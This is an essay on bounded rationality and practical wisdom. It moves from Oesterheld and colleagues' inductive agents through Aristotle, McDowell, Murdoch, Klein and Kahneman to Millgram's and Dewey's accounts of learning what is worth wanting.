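Oesterheld and colleagues consider a choice between a sure 0.6 and the value of the 10^100-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Standard Bayesian theory assumes that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so the only rational course is to work out the digit and take the bet if the digit is 1. For anyone who can't work out the digit, it seems sensible to take the 0.6.

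In the repeated version, the agent chooses in round t between the 2^t-th binary digit of pi and a sure payment x, which may change from round to round. The example assumes that half of pi's binary digits are 1 and that there is no shortcut for predicting them, though nobody has proved either.

The hypothesis "take x" promises x. Its record is always exactly 0, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must be at least x.

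Suppose the hypothesis "bet on the digit" has a promise of 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of the hypothesis will bring 0.5 on average, and the record will rise by about 0.01 per test. The agent must therefore estimate at least 0.49 from some round on. The same argument works for every promise below 0.5, so in the limit the estimate must be at least 0.5.

The agent's estimates must therefore be at least the larger of x and 0.5, and it must earn that much on average to avoid overestimating. Suppose x alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Always taking x and always betting on the digit both earn 0.5 on average. To earn the required 0.6, the agent has to bet when x is 0.3 and take the sure payment when x is 0.7, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The agent ends up treating the digit like a coin toss, although the definition doesn't use probability.

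### An offer that pays only those who refuse it

Suppose an agent can take a certain payoff of 1/2 or open a box. The box contains 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, takes the 1/2, and is empty otherwise. No agent can both know everything and always take the better option here. If it knows it will take the 1/2, it knows the box contains 1, so it should open the box. If it knows it will open the box, it knows the box is empty, so it should take the 1/2.

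A boundedly rational inductive agent avoids the contradiction because it doesn't have to know in advance what each option is worth. The hypothesis "take the 1/2", with a promised reward of 1/2, always yields that reward, so the agent must earn at least 1/2 on average in the long run. It gets nothing whenever it opens the box, so the share of rounds in which it does so must tend to zero.

The agent leaves a full box behind every time, so one could object that its regret is 1/2 per choice. But it can't get the 1 by changing its choice, since the box would then be empty. If it had a coin whose result can't be predicted when the offer is made, it could make its regret small. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this, but think a theory of rational choice should also apply to an agent without a coin.

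### Guarantees, lotteries and games

The arguments in these two examples are special cases of general theorems. Suppose that in every round the agent can easily identify an option and easily compute an amount that the option will at least pay. Then, in the limit, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those amounts. So nobody can keep extracting money from an agent who can walk away. This result partly overlaps with the money pump arguments, but it doesn't assume that the agent's preferences are transitive or complete.

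By another theorem, if one option in each round is a lottery whose mean the agent can easily compute, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of those means. When all the options are such lotteries, the agent learns to choose the one with the highest mean. The result also holds for sequences, like the digits of pi, that are fixed but look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. So these agents end up maximising expected reward where they can, although the definition doesn't assume von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

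The result for games restricts behavior less. When two such agents play the same game repeatedly, each gets in the long run at least what it could guarantee with its best single strategy. For any pattern of joint play that gives both more than this minimum, there are two such agents whose play settles arbitrarily close to it. Two such agents can even learn to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where fictitious play and regret learning both lead players to defect.

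To prove this, Oesterheld and colleagues design agents that follow the pattern most of the time. In a small share of rounds, one agent tests the hypotheses that promise more than its estimate, while the other does whatever hurts the first agent most. This gives the hypotheses terrible records, so the first agent can keep rejecting them. But the designer has arranged for the tests and punishments to coincide, so the theorem shows that such agents can cooperate but gives little reason to expect cooperation from two agents who learned separately. As with the hunters and their deer and hares, many different outcomes are consistent with rationality in this sense.

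### Only in the long run

A boundedly rational inductive agent may make a million foolish choices in a row, because no finite number of mistakes affects a limit. We therefore can't use this standard to judge whether a pilot with thirty years' experience is rational, and it is even less useful for judging someone who chooses a career once. The standard also requires testing to continue forever, but its rewards don't specially account for a test that ends the series, such as one that sinks a ship.

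The set of hypotheses matters as much as the number of rounds. A pilot can meet the standard perfectly without learning to read the swell if none of his hypotheses involves it. A larger set makes the standard more demanding, but it also requires more computing and more tests.

The agents are also short-sighted by design, since each hypothesis promises a reward only for the current round. In the earlier example, A always pays 1 more than B, but each choice of A lowers later payoffs from both. Once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the hypothesis "take A", which promises exactly what A will pay next, always keeps its promise. The standard therefore requires the agent to make the meliorating pigeon's mistake, taking A nearly every time and ending up with 1 a round on the original scale when it could have had 4.

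Finally, the theory takes the rewards as given. If the smuggler's pilot receives 1 for each cargo of weapons he lands and 0 for each one he loses, he can learn to land them as reliably as the conditions require, but the deaths those weapons cause will not affect the result of any test he makes.

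## Trained perception of what a situation calls for

The smuggler's pilot reads the water well, but on Aristotle's view he hasn't learned to see the deaths the weapons will cause as a reason to turn back, and landing more cargoes won't teach him to. Aristotle thought people learn to see such reasons through years of practice, much as pilots learn to spot a sandbar from the way the swell breaks. A person who has learned to recognise what a situation calls for, and does it for the sake of good ends, has practical wisdom, or *phronesis*.

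Aristotle's word for a virtue is *hexis*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle* explains as an active condition and not a mindless routine. A generous person gives freely to one friend but refuses another who would gamble the money away, so generosity can't be a single response fixed by repetition. The practice that develops it therefore can't be the kind that left Adams's rats pressing a lever for food they now disliked.

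### Learning to enjoy the right things

Burnyeat (1980), in *Aristotle on learning to be good*, reconstructs Aristotle's account of how this learning works. The learner must first know that an act is just or noble, which Aristotle calls "the that", before understanding why it is, which he calls "the because". Suppose a father makes his daughter share her sweets with her brother and tells her that this is fair. At first she takes his word for it, but by sharing under his guidance she can find out for herself that he was right.

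Burnyeat argues that a child learns that an act is worth doing by doing it and coming to enjoy it. She learns to value fairness if she comes to enjoy sharing because it is fair, but if she enjoys it only because her father praises her, she has learned that praise is pleasant. Burnyeat thinks nobody can fully appreciate the value of such acts without taking pleasure in them. Aristotle therefore treats pleasure as a sign of character. A man who gladly gives up a bodily pleasure is temperate, whereas one who resents giving it up is not.

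The daughter still lacks practical wisdom, because she can't yet explain why sharing is fair. Once she can, she will also be able to use the explanation to correct what she sees as fair. She may notice, for instance, that equal shares are unfair when her brother has had no lunch. But explaining why acts are fair doesn't help someone who has never learned that any particular act is fair, which is why Aristotle thought his lectures on ethics would be useless to people without a good upbringing.

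Aristotle thought rules of conduct were so inexact that even a person with the whole explanation has to look at each case. On Burnyeat's reading, we absorb a general attitude from scattered examples, and no set of precepts fully expresses it.

### What a kind person knows

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, turned this idea into an argument about what practical reason is. A kind person reliably behaves kindly when the situation requires it. She acts *because* the situation requires it, rather than from instinct like a lioness defending her cubs, so she must be aware of the requirement. McDowell concludes that kindness is a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement, and that this sensitivity is a kind of knowledge, resembling perception. The kind person doesn't need the word "kind" to have this knowledge, as long as she thinks of what she does as the thing to do.

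If kindness never leads to wrong conduct, a kind person must be sensitive to people's rights as well as their feelings. Sometimes an act will upset one person, but another person has a right to it, and indulging the first person's feelings would be wrong. McDowell generalises this argument and concludes that nobody fully has one virtue without having them all.

One objection is that two people can see the same thing and only one of them act on it. McDowell, following Aristotle, replies that they don't see quite the same thing, because a contrary desire clouds the view of the one who fails to act. He also draws on Aristotle's distinction between virtue and continence, which is doing the right thing by overcoming an inclination not to. Suppose a pilot flies medicine through a storm to a hospital that has run out. If she weighs the danger against the patients' need and decides the need is greater,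 we can't distinguish her from someone who longs to turn back but resists. McDowell therefore says that, for a truly brave person, the need *silences* the danger. She knows the danger is there, but in this situation it is no reason to turn back.

She would stay in port if the cargo were cough drops. McDowell accepts this, and says in a note that how grave the risk is, compared with what is at stake, affects whether courage requires facing it at all. This makes silencing much more believable, but it also means that something very like weighing has to happen before silencing.

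People also differ in which fact strikes them as most important. Wallace (1991), in *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, imagines a driver who stops on the way home to push a stranger's car out of a snow bank. The driver wants to help people in need and believes the stranger needs help. If the driver were taking a badly injured friend to hospital, the same desire and belief would still explain stopping, but stopping would be wrong. McDowell explains why a good driver stops in one case and not the other by appealing to what the driver sees as salient, which he thinks reflects a person's whole conception of how to live.

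### Following a rule that nobody can write down

Perhaps the driver has a rule, such as "help strangers unless someone else needs you more". McDowell thinks no adult's moral outlook can be captured in rules of this kind. However subtle the rules, their author will eventually meet a case where applying them mechanically seems wrong to her, even if she hasn't changed her mind since writing them. Philosophers call this thesis uncodifiability.

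The thesis seems to make moral judgement arbitrary, because a rational person treats like cases alike, and a rule determines which cases are alike. McDowell replies with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, convinced that he is going on in the same way. What he wrote up to 1000 fits both the hypothesis that he understood the instruction as we do and the hypothesis that he never did.

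McDowell thinks we are justified in being confident that the rest of us will write 1002. With the philosopher Stanley Cavell, he traces this confidence to the reactions people share, including their sense of what is similar to what. We would like to say that a grasp of the rule in our minds guarantees the answer, but he thinks such a hidden mental mechanism adds nothing to our confidence. The evidence for it is always a finite stretch of answers and explanations, which would fit either hypothesis.

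If even arithmetic depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way, we can't dismiss a moral judgement just because it depends on such a sense more obviously. Someone who has run out of arguments and says "Don't you see?" may be pointing to something real.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that judgement without a formula can't be rational, but it gives no reason to think that there is no formula. Wallace adds that McDowell's target is a caricature, since moral principles don't have to work mechanically. Under Kant's principle, for example, I should act only on policies that I could will everyone to follow. That may imply that I should be helpful, but I still need judgement to work out what would help. Wallace also distinguishes a full account of the good life, which may well be impossible to codify, from moral limits on how people pursue their lives, which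 it may be possible to codify.

Neither side has proved its case. Philosophers have found counterexamples to many simple moral codes, which is some evidence for McDowell, but we would expect the same if the right code were complicated and nobody had yet worked it out. Moral reasons may still be good ones without a code. Bakhurst (2022) defends McDowell on this point in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, arguing that ordinary moral reasons don't need a further grounding in pure practical reason.

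### The mother-in-law who looks again

McDowell credits Iris Murdoch with the idea that selfish fantasy distorts what we see. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), Murdoch describes a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. M finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, brusque and tiresomely juvenile. She behaves perfectly throughout, so D never suspects what she thinks. Then M tells herself that she may be snobbish and is certainly jealous, and that she should look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and youthful rather than childish.

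Murdoch supposes that D has emigrated or died, so that M's behaviour can't change. Many philosophers of the time located morality in choices and public acts, and on their view M has done nothing. Murdoch thinks M has obviously done something admirable. She calls it attention, a just and loving effort to see another person as they are. Attention goes on all the time and shapes the world we see when we choose, so most of the choosing is done before the moment of choice.

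Choosing by calculation starts with a list of options, and attention helps determine what gets on the list. If M still thought of D as a rude girl, she might never consider asking her to stay. Similarly, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess grandmasters quickly identified the most promising moves, while mediocre players often didn't consider the best ones at all. They couldn't have fixed this by evaluating their options more carefully.

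But D may really be rude. Murdoch grants that some people would say M was deluding herself, and replies that she is imagining a case in which justice or love moves M. Murdoch can stipulate this in her own example, but M can't settle by stipulation whether she is deluding herself, and a kindly illusion might feel to her exactly like seeing D justly.

### Oakeshott's cyclists

Michael Oakeshott came to a similar view of practical knowledge by a different route. His essay *Rational Conduct* (1950) discusses the Victorians who designed bloomers as rational dress for women cyclists. They believed they had set custom aside and considered only the bicycle and the human body. Oakeshott asks why, then, they stopped at bloomers and didn't go on to shorts. He answers that they had really been asking what would suit both a bicycle and an English girl of 1880, and that they had answered that question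 well.

Oakeshott concluded that people can't fix an end from outside an activity and then work out the means. Someone who has never cooked doesn't know which results to aim for or which questions to ask, and a cookery book is useful only to someone who already knows something about cooking. He therefore defined rational conduct as faithfulness to our knowledge of how to carry on the activity we are engaged in.

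People can also know how to smuggle, and an expert smuggler may be very faithful to that knowledge. Oakeshott could reply that a smuggler also takes part in the moral life of a society, which has its own standards. But the same problem arises when the society's standards are bad. Oakeshott thought reformers could draw on what was already present in a tradition, and argued in *Political Education* (1951) that the best case for giving women the vote was that the law already treated them as equals in most other ways. That argument would have helped women much less a century earlier, when the law did not yet treat them that way.

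### Does the expert think?

McDowell and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that a good person often sees what to do and does it without deliberating, but they disagreed about whether this involves reason. Dreyfus began the dispute with his 2005 lecture *Overcoming the Myth of the Mental*. In his view, people follow rules as beginners and stop once they become experts. An expert absorbed in an activity does what the situation draws her to do, and uses concepts only when something goes wrong or she steps back. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who began to miss easy throws to first base when he had time to think, but could still make hard ones when he didn't.

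McDowell answered that people can use reason without stepping back from what they are doing. A chess master playing at speed can tell you what his move was for if you interrupt him. A woman who catches a frisbee knows what she is doing in a way that a dog catching one does not, though neither deliberates. Knoblauch's trouble shows that watching yourself throw can ruin the throw, but McDowell saw no reason to conclude that Knoblauch's good throws had nothing to do with his understanding of the game.

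Reason was at work in my act, then, only if I can explain the act. But people often give sincere and mistaken explanations of what they did, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. The chess master's fluent answer is therefore weak evidence that the reason he gives guided his move. But Dreyfus has to show that concepts play no role in expert action, which is a much stronger claim than that experts don't stop to think.

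Aristotle supports both of them only in part. He calls practical wisdom the "eye of the soul", but Finnigan (2015), in *Phronēsis in Aristotle*, points out that Aristotle also makes it the excellence of the calculating part of the mind and says that deliberating well is the mark of the wise person. He holds that virtuous action comes from rational choice, which comes from deliberation. If virtue requires practical wisdom, and practical wisdom requires deliberation, how can anyone act virtuously on the spot?

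McDowell's solution is to treat deliberation as a reconstruction. A brave person who acts in a sudden emergency has no time to deliberate, and Aristotle thinks such acts are especially good evidence of courage, but we can still set out her reasons afterwards as if she had worked them out. This account fits emergencies well, but it fits hard cases badly because the answer is often not apparent. Someone deciding whether to move a confused parent into a home, for example, usually has to think for weeks. McDowell allows that seeing a situation clearly can take effort and that general considerations can help. But then his wise person is deliberating in the ordinary sense, and perception is at most the start and end of that deliberation.

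### How fire commanders decide

Firefighters have to choose well in seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 of them, with 23 years' experience on average, each about a difficult incident he had handled. They identified 156 points at which a commander could have acted differently. Fewer than 12% of these showed any sign that he had compared two or more options. In over 80%, he had recognised the situation as typical of a kind he knew and had taken the action typical for it.

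Retrospective interviews can make decisions seem simpler than they were. The interviewers tried to guard against this by first asking for evidence of rules and comparisons, and looking for other explanations only when they found none. The percentages show how commanders remember deciding, not that their decisions were good.

The commanders came up with a first plan through recognition, then tested it by imagining carrying it out. They changed the plan if they foresaw a problem, and went on to another only if they couldn't fix it.

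Daniel Kahneman, who had spent his career showing how badly intuition can fail, worked with Gary Klein to find where they disagreed, and in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they reported that they mostly agreed. They adopted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory. So people can trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. A burning building gives signs before it collapses, but a stock probably gives no public sign that it is about to rise, because buyers would already have acted on it.

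An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt strongly that he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident in them. In some environments, people even learn the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He was infecting them himself, because he examined their tongues by touch and didn't wash his hands between patients.

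In another case from their article, experienced nurses could detect infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but at first couldn't say how. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about particular babies, then used those cues to train new nurses. Some of the cues had not appeared in the medical literature. So an expert's inability to state what she knows doesn't show that nobody can state it.

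The other case is more troubling for McDowell. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg reported a study of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a simple weighted formula to each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, because they applied the same weights every time. Many of the clinicians would no doubt have felt that the formula missed something. McDowell's evidence against moral codes is a similar feeling that applying the code in a particular case would be wrong, and Goldberg's result shows that such a feeling can be mistaken. But Goldberg could check the formulas against an independent diagnosis, and nobody has an equivalent check for moral judgement.

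### Moral judgement and feedback

Some moral judgement meets Kahneman and Klein's two conditions quite well. Most people can hear tension or tiredness in a familiar voice. Someone who tries to comfort a friend soon finds out whether it worked, and a kind person can learn from many such attempts.

The conditions are much harder to meet when we judge what we owe people. We get no test result showing whether breaking a promise was justified. An act may affect strangers years later, and the smuggler's pilot never meets the wounded. A bullying manager may hear no complaints because his staff are afraid of him, and conclude that his manner is fine. Like the typhoid doctor, he may even cause what he expects to find. If he treats people as sullen and lazy, they are likely to become so, which confirms his opinion of them.

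Guilt and the approval of others provide feedback, but the agent and those others have had much the same upbringing. People harmed by an act give better feedback, because they have often noticed what the agent missed. They may still disagree with the agent about whether the harm was justified, and it is hard to say what further experience would settle that.

Kahneman and Klein also found that experts are usually good at some tasks in their field and not others. An auditor may be very good with accounts receivable but poor at spotting fraud. If moral skill is like this, a person could be excellent at judging how to comfort a friend and terrible at judging what is fair to foreigners. This unevenness fits everyday experience better than McDowell's claim that the virtues are a single sensitivity, though he could answer that such a person's kindness is incomplete.

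### A bad upbringing

Now suppose a boy grows up in a slave-owning family. His father tells him that returning runaways is just, takes him along, and praises him for helping. In time he comes to enjoy it because he thinks it is just. He has gone through every step the girl with the sweets did, and when he meets a runaway he seems to see at once what he must do. He is wrong, but he cannot tell that from his pleasure or his confidence.

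McDowell doesn't think anyone could prove it to the boy from a neutral standpoint. He thinks we can still give the boy reasons, describe the runaway's situation in a way that changes how he sees it, and ask him what justice is for. McDowell also says his view gives us reason to be humble, since moral reality is very hard to see clearly. This is good advice, but the boy has no particular reason to apply it to runaways.

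The case of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett made famous in ethics in 1974, suggests that attention can overcome training. Huck believes that helping Jim escape from slavery is stealing, so he sets off to turn Jim in. When he meets two men hunting runaways, he finds himself lying to protect his friend, and he then blames himself for weakness. After their journey together, he responds to Jim as a person, against his own principles.

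Readers know that Huck's sympathy is right and his conscience is wrong, but Huck can't tell from his own experience which is perception and which is prejudice. A general principle might have helped him. In Bentham's calculation, Jim's pain counts whether or not anyone has learned to notice it, so a person who distrusts his own upbringing has a reason to calculate as well as rely on what he perceives. But he also has to have learned that everyone's pain counts.

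### The wise person as the standard

If no code tells us what is right, we seem to need the wise person's judgment. Wallace compares McDowell's wise person to a wine connoisseur, who can explain what makes a particular claret good without having a formula for good wine in general. On this model, a good wine is one that connoisseurs agree in approving for such reasons, and a right act is one that wise people would approve. This account is circular if a wise person is defined as someone who reliably sees which acts are right.

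Aristotle's text contains another circle, because he says that nobody can be good without practical wisdom or practically wise without good character. Finnigan points out that the circle is harmless if it only means that the two always occur together, but it looks vicious as an account of how people acquire them. One possible solution is that ordinary people already have practical intelligence, which becomes wisdom as their character improves. Burnyeat's learner could develop wisdom and character gradually, starting with acts she has not chosen for herself.

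That doesn't help identify the wise. Researchers who study firefighters have a similar difficulty and often rely on colleagues to tell them who the experts are. But when colleagues say that a fire would have spread less under a different captain, they are talking about how fires spread, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the captain. There is no such independent record for judging moral experts.

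Wallace adds that connoisseurs set a credible standard only if they largely agree, and thoughtful people today disagree about how much to give to charity or when to sacrifice a career for a friend. McDowell could reply that wisdom exists within communities that do agree. Wallace thinks outsiders would then have no more reason to accept it than to share a taste for twelve-tone music. He doesn't consider these objections decisive, and suggests keeping the connoisseur's trained judgement while still looking for general principles to guide it. This seems more sensible than relying on trained judgement alone, especially where poor feedback has done little to correct it.

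### Wisdom as a skill

Several philosophers have recently tried to explain practical wisdom as a skill, partly to make it less mysterious. Julia Annas, in *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), distinguishes a skill from a routine such as driving the same way to work every day. A learner who wants to play the piano well has to understand what her teacher is doing and why, and then play in her own way. In *Wisdom as an Expert Skill* (2013), Jason Swartwood draws on Klein's research to argue that a wise person's grasp of how to live is the same kind of expertise as a firefighter's. On his account, this expertise includes deliberation and self-monitoring as well as intuition. Cheng-hung Tsai defends a skill theory at greater length in *Wisdom* (2023).

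Hard cases don't undermine Swartwood's view, since his experts deliberate when recognition fails them, but the need for feedback is still an objection. Jacobs (2023) describes practical wisdom as a sound grasp of the ethically relevant features of situations, acts and agents. He says it answers to an authority outside the individual but allows for many different ways of living well. If so, a person can be wrong about how to live, but it is harder to see how practice alone would reveal the mistake.

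Aristotle thought that wisdom differs from craft. A craftsman who makes a mistake on purpose is better at his craft than one who makes it by accident, but a deliberate mistake counts more heavily against a person's wisdom than an accidental one. A pilot who deliberately runs a ship aground may be an excellent pilot, but a man who deliberately betrays his friend for money lacks wisdom, however cleverly he does it. A theory of wisdom as a skill therefore has to include caring about the right things, whereas firefighters don't have to learn from fires that they are worth putting out.

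## Whether experience can teach what is worth wanting

Firefighters spend their careers getting better at pursuing an end they already had when they joined. If Hume was right that reason only serves the ends we already have, everything we learn about how to act likewise only helps us pursue those ends. On this view, experience may cause us to want new things, but it can't show us that they are worth wanting. If experience can show us this, rationality involves more than calculating from fixed desires, and someone who always chooses the best means to her ends may still have failed to learn what else is worth wanting.

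### The dying tree

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, describes an acquaintance named Michelle who looked after plants in offices and once found a tree that had lost nearly all its leaves. Part of her job was to keep replacement costs down, so she pruned the tree, cleared away the dead material, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone. The tree recovered, and she was thrilled. Although she had set out to save her employer money, she concluded from the experience that she liked bringing living things back to health through her own skill and persistence, and that her next job should involve doing so.

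Millgram calls this practical induction. While ordinary induction goes from particular observations to a general belief, practical induction goes from judgements that particular things were worth doing to the general judgement that things of that kind are worth doing. For Millgram, Michelle's pleasure in the work is itself a judgement that the work is desirable. She doesn't infer this judgement, just as someone who sees milk in the refrigerator doesn't infer that there is milk. She then identifies the challenge of reviving something as what was good about the work, generalises to other living things, and uses the result to choose a job.

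Displeasure can teach in the same way. Pat, another of Millgram's examples, waited tables in New York while trying to become a dancer. She lost one job after another, each sooner than the last, and fell behind with her rent and errands. She told herself, "I'm crying all the time, so I must not be doing the right thing." She quit on the first day of a new job, before she had taken an order. According to Pat, she gave up waitressing because she took the bad feeling as a sign that it was wrong for her, not as a way to avoid feeling bad.

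In a 2004 article, Millgram suggested that interest and boredom also guide us, by directing our attention to what is worth exploring. This is plausible, since problems that a student finds interesting often turn out to be worth studying. But if boredom is an observation, it must be an observation of something, and it is hard to say what. Pismenny (2022) considers four ways of specifying what boredom responds to on the philosopher Andreas Elpidorou's account, and argues that they all fail. Besser (2023) argues that the interesting is a different value from the pleasant. If so, someone who is interested but miserable, as many people are while writing a book, has one observation in favor of the activity and one against it.

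### Was there a deeper desire all along?

An instrumentalist can instead say that Michelle always wanted pleasure and has now learned that reviving trees is a way to get it. On this view, she has learned a fact about means and has not acquired a new end.

Millgram replies that this confuses a sign with a goal. People who investigate something usually end up more convinced, but they were trying to find the truth, not to feel convinced. Someone who wanted only convictions could seek out smooth salesmen. Millgram thinks this plan would defeat itself, because we stop being convinced once we know that we would have been convinced anyway. Similarly, a pleasure feels hollow once we think it is unrelated to whether its object is any good.

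Suppose a man enjoys his colleagues' compliments until he learns that his boss told them to flatter him. Most people in his position would say that their earlier pleasure was a mistake. If pleasure had been their only goal, they would have no reason to say this, since they got it.

The instrumentalist can look for a different underlying desire. Millgram imagines someone who sets out to buy a blender, decides on a food processor instead, and ends up with a set of expensive spices. When he switches to the food processor, we might say he really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. When he buys the spices, we have to say he wanted excitement in the kitchen. Each new desire explains his choice only after he has made it. A desire general enough to cover every case would be a desire for happiness, but nobody can choose means to happiness without first working out what it would consist in, so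 he still has to learn what to pursue.

The instrumentalist is right that Michelle must already have been disposed to enjoy reviving a tree, or she would not have enjoyed it. But that disposition isn't a desire, just as being disposed to believe there is milk when you see some isn't already a belief about milk.

### Why an agent would need to learn ends

In *Practical Induction* (1997), Millgram argues that we could not do without this kind of learning. Buckareff sets out the argument in a review of the book. Suppose someone enters a field that is new to her and learns only facts. She may learn that an action leads to a certain result, but to act on this she must desire that result or something it brings about. She formed her desires before she knew that such results existed, so there will often be "no matching desire waiting to meet it". She would know a lot about her new surroundings but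 have no way to decide what to do in them.

In *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, an interview, Millgram contrasts people with migrating birds. Winter comes at the same time every year, so a seasonal urge to fly south is enough for a bird. People keep inventing new occupations, and neither evolution nor their parents could have given them the goals each one requires.

Millgram also connects the argument to what makes someone a single agent. Anyone who asks "What should I do?" assumes that someone can act on the answer. Acting on it requires concerns that fit together well enough to guide action, so a person must be able to judge, for example, when her work matters more than her garden. He argues that such judgements can come only from practical induction, and that anyone deliberating is therefore entitled to rely on it.

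The reward learner from the earlier discussion of Q-learning is a problem for this argument. It can learn to act well in a harbour it has never seen, guided by a reward signal that never changes, so it doesn't need a new end for each new harbour. Millgram could answer that the reward signal isn't one of the learner's ends, since the learner uses it to find out what to pursue. But then a creature with fixed signals may behave exactly like one that discovers what is worth wanting. The difference is that the second creature's signals can be wrong about something. Millgram's argument shows that agents in new surroundings need some way to form new priorities, but not that the priorities they form are correct.

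Millgram also argues from the fact that we can't want things at will. Shemmer (2020), in *Instrumentalism and Desiring at Will*, describes the argument's target as the claim that desires give us reasons without support from any other fact. If that were true, it would be convenient to adopt desires that are easy to satisfy. A bored clerk could start wanting to file papers. Millgram points out that we can't do this, just as we can't decide to believe whatever we like, and he takes this to show that desires, like beliefs, need grounds. However, we can't become hungry at will either, and hunger doesn't need grounds.

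### Dewey's experiments

John Dewey argued in the 1920s that people should test their values much as scientists test hypotheses. In *The Construction of Good* (1929), he distinguishes what we enjoy from what is enjoyable, and what we desire from what is desirable. To say that something satisfies you is to report a fact, while to call it satisfactory is to predict that it will go on serving you once you take its conditions and consequences into account. He says that only a child tries to settle whether something is desirable by repeating "I want it".

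The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey’s Moral Philosophy* gives the example of a woman who loves ice cream but can't digest lactose. After she connects the ice cream with her stomach aches, she considers giving it up, taking pills, or switching to a lactose-free kind. She judges that the lactose-free kind would be best, which is the kind of hypothesis the entry sums up as "try it, you'll like it". She then tries it. If it tastes as good and she feels well, her experience supports the judgement; otherwise, she revises it.

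Millgram treats a pleasure as a judgement, whereas Dewey treats it as raising a question, which a person answers by looking at what the pleasure depends on and what it leads to. Dewey's method therefore rules out many pleasures that would seem worth pursuing after a single good experience. It applies to ends as well as means. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a woman on her way to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to bridge it is narrow at one end, and she has poor balance. Once she knows what getting to the lake would involve, she may reasonably decide that she doesn't want to go.

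One objection is that she rejects the lake only because she wants to avoid injury, so her reasoning still depends on an end she already had. Dewey accepts that every deliberation takes some likings for granted, but says she can examine those likings at another time. A scientist likewise relies on instruments whose accuracy she isn't checking at the moment.

The experiment can also change the person who judges its result, which is a harder problem. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a man is buying a suit for job interviews. He has always cared more about price than style, but he expects to care more about style once he has a better job. Suppose he buys the stylish suit, gets the job and is pleased with his choice. He may have discovered that style is worth paying for, or he may have spent a year among people who dress well and come to share their taste, and he would be equally pleased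 in either case.

### Emotion as a learning system

Peter Railton suggests that emotion might do the learning. In *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), he argues that research on the brain supports a view of emotion as a flexible learning system, whereas many psychologists have treated moral intuitions as crude emotional reflexes.

Some of the evidence he reviews in *Moral Learning* (2016) comes from rats in mazes. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain activity retraces the routes it took and also traces shortcuts it has never taken. At a fork, the activity traces each path ahead in turn. If the rat then chooses a path and doesn't hear the click of the food tray opening, the activity can trace the other path, and the rat turns round. The rat is comparing what happened with what it expected and imagining alternatives, not just repeating whatever has brought food before.

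Railton thinks people learn about each other in a similar way. Imagining how things are for someone else gives us evidence about what helps and harms that person, and our feelings adjust to it. He concludes that people can come to disapprove of what their community approves of. This would explain how Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim could be better informed than the principles Huck had been taught.

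But the rats already wanted food. They learned where it was and how to reach it, and an instrumentalist accepts that experience can teach this. To show that emotion tracks value, Railton needs evidence that emotion can correct what a creature finds rewarding, and the maze experiments don't provide it. Empathy is a better candidate, because another person's suffering can make a previously enjoyable act unpleasant, though empathy also depends on whom one has learned to notice.

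*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that even if sophisticated learning produces our moral intuitions, philosophers still have to explain why we should trust those intuitions. This seems right, since the boy in the slave-owning family may have been an excellent learner.

### Wants that reward installs

A conditioning theorist can explain all the cases so far without mentioning value, because reward strengthens whatever came before it. Suppose a woman tries a slot machine while waiting for a friend, wins, and is thrilled. She wins again the next week, concludes that gambling is exciting, and starts planning her holidays around casinos. Just as Michelle did, she began for one reason, enjoyed herself, generalised, and planned accordingly. If this sequence can produce a taste for slot machines, going through it doesn't show that Michelle is right to find reviving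 trees worthwhile.

Millgram accepts that pleasure can mislead, as in drug addiction. He compares it with eyesight, which conjurors and pickpockets can fool but which nobody could do without. The comparison helps explain why occasional mistakes need not discredit pleasure. But we can check what we see by touching things, and it is less clear how we check our pleasures.

Addiction also involves more than misleading pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed in 1993 that addictive drugs make the brain systems behind wanting increasingly sensitive, while the pleasure of taking the drug need not grow and may fade. In a 1991 study by Richard Lamb and colleagues, people with a history of heroin use kept working for low-dose morphine injections even though they rated the effects no differently from a placebo's. Such a person wants the drug without observing anything favourable about it,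 so Millgram can say that this isn't practical induction, but that reply doesn't cover the first few weeks of use, when the drug feels wonderful.

Deprivation can keep people from learning what is worth wanting, because they may stop wanting what they can't have. Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Philosophers call the result an adaptive preference. Amartya Sen cited a survey carried out near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows were generally treated worse. Some of the widows may have felt ill and thought it improper to say so. But if many had come to think of their condition as normal, they would have had no displeasure to learn from.

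Millgram's own theory makes this worse. In *Ethics Done Right* (2005), he argues that pleasure and displeasure respond mainly to changes in how well one's life is going. If so, someone whose life has always been bad will get very little warning from her feelings.

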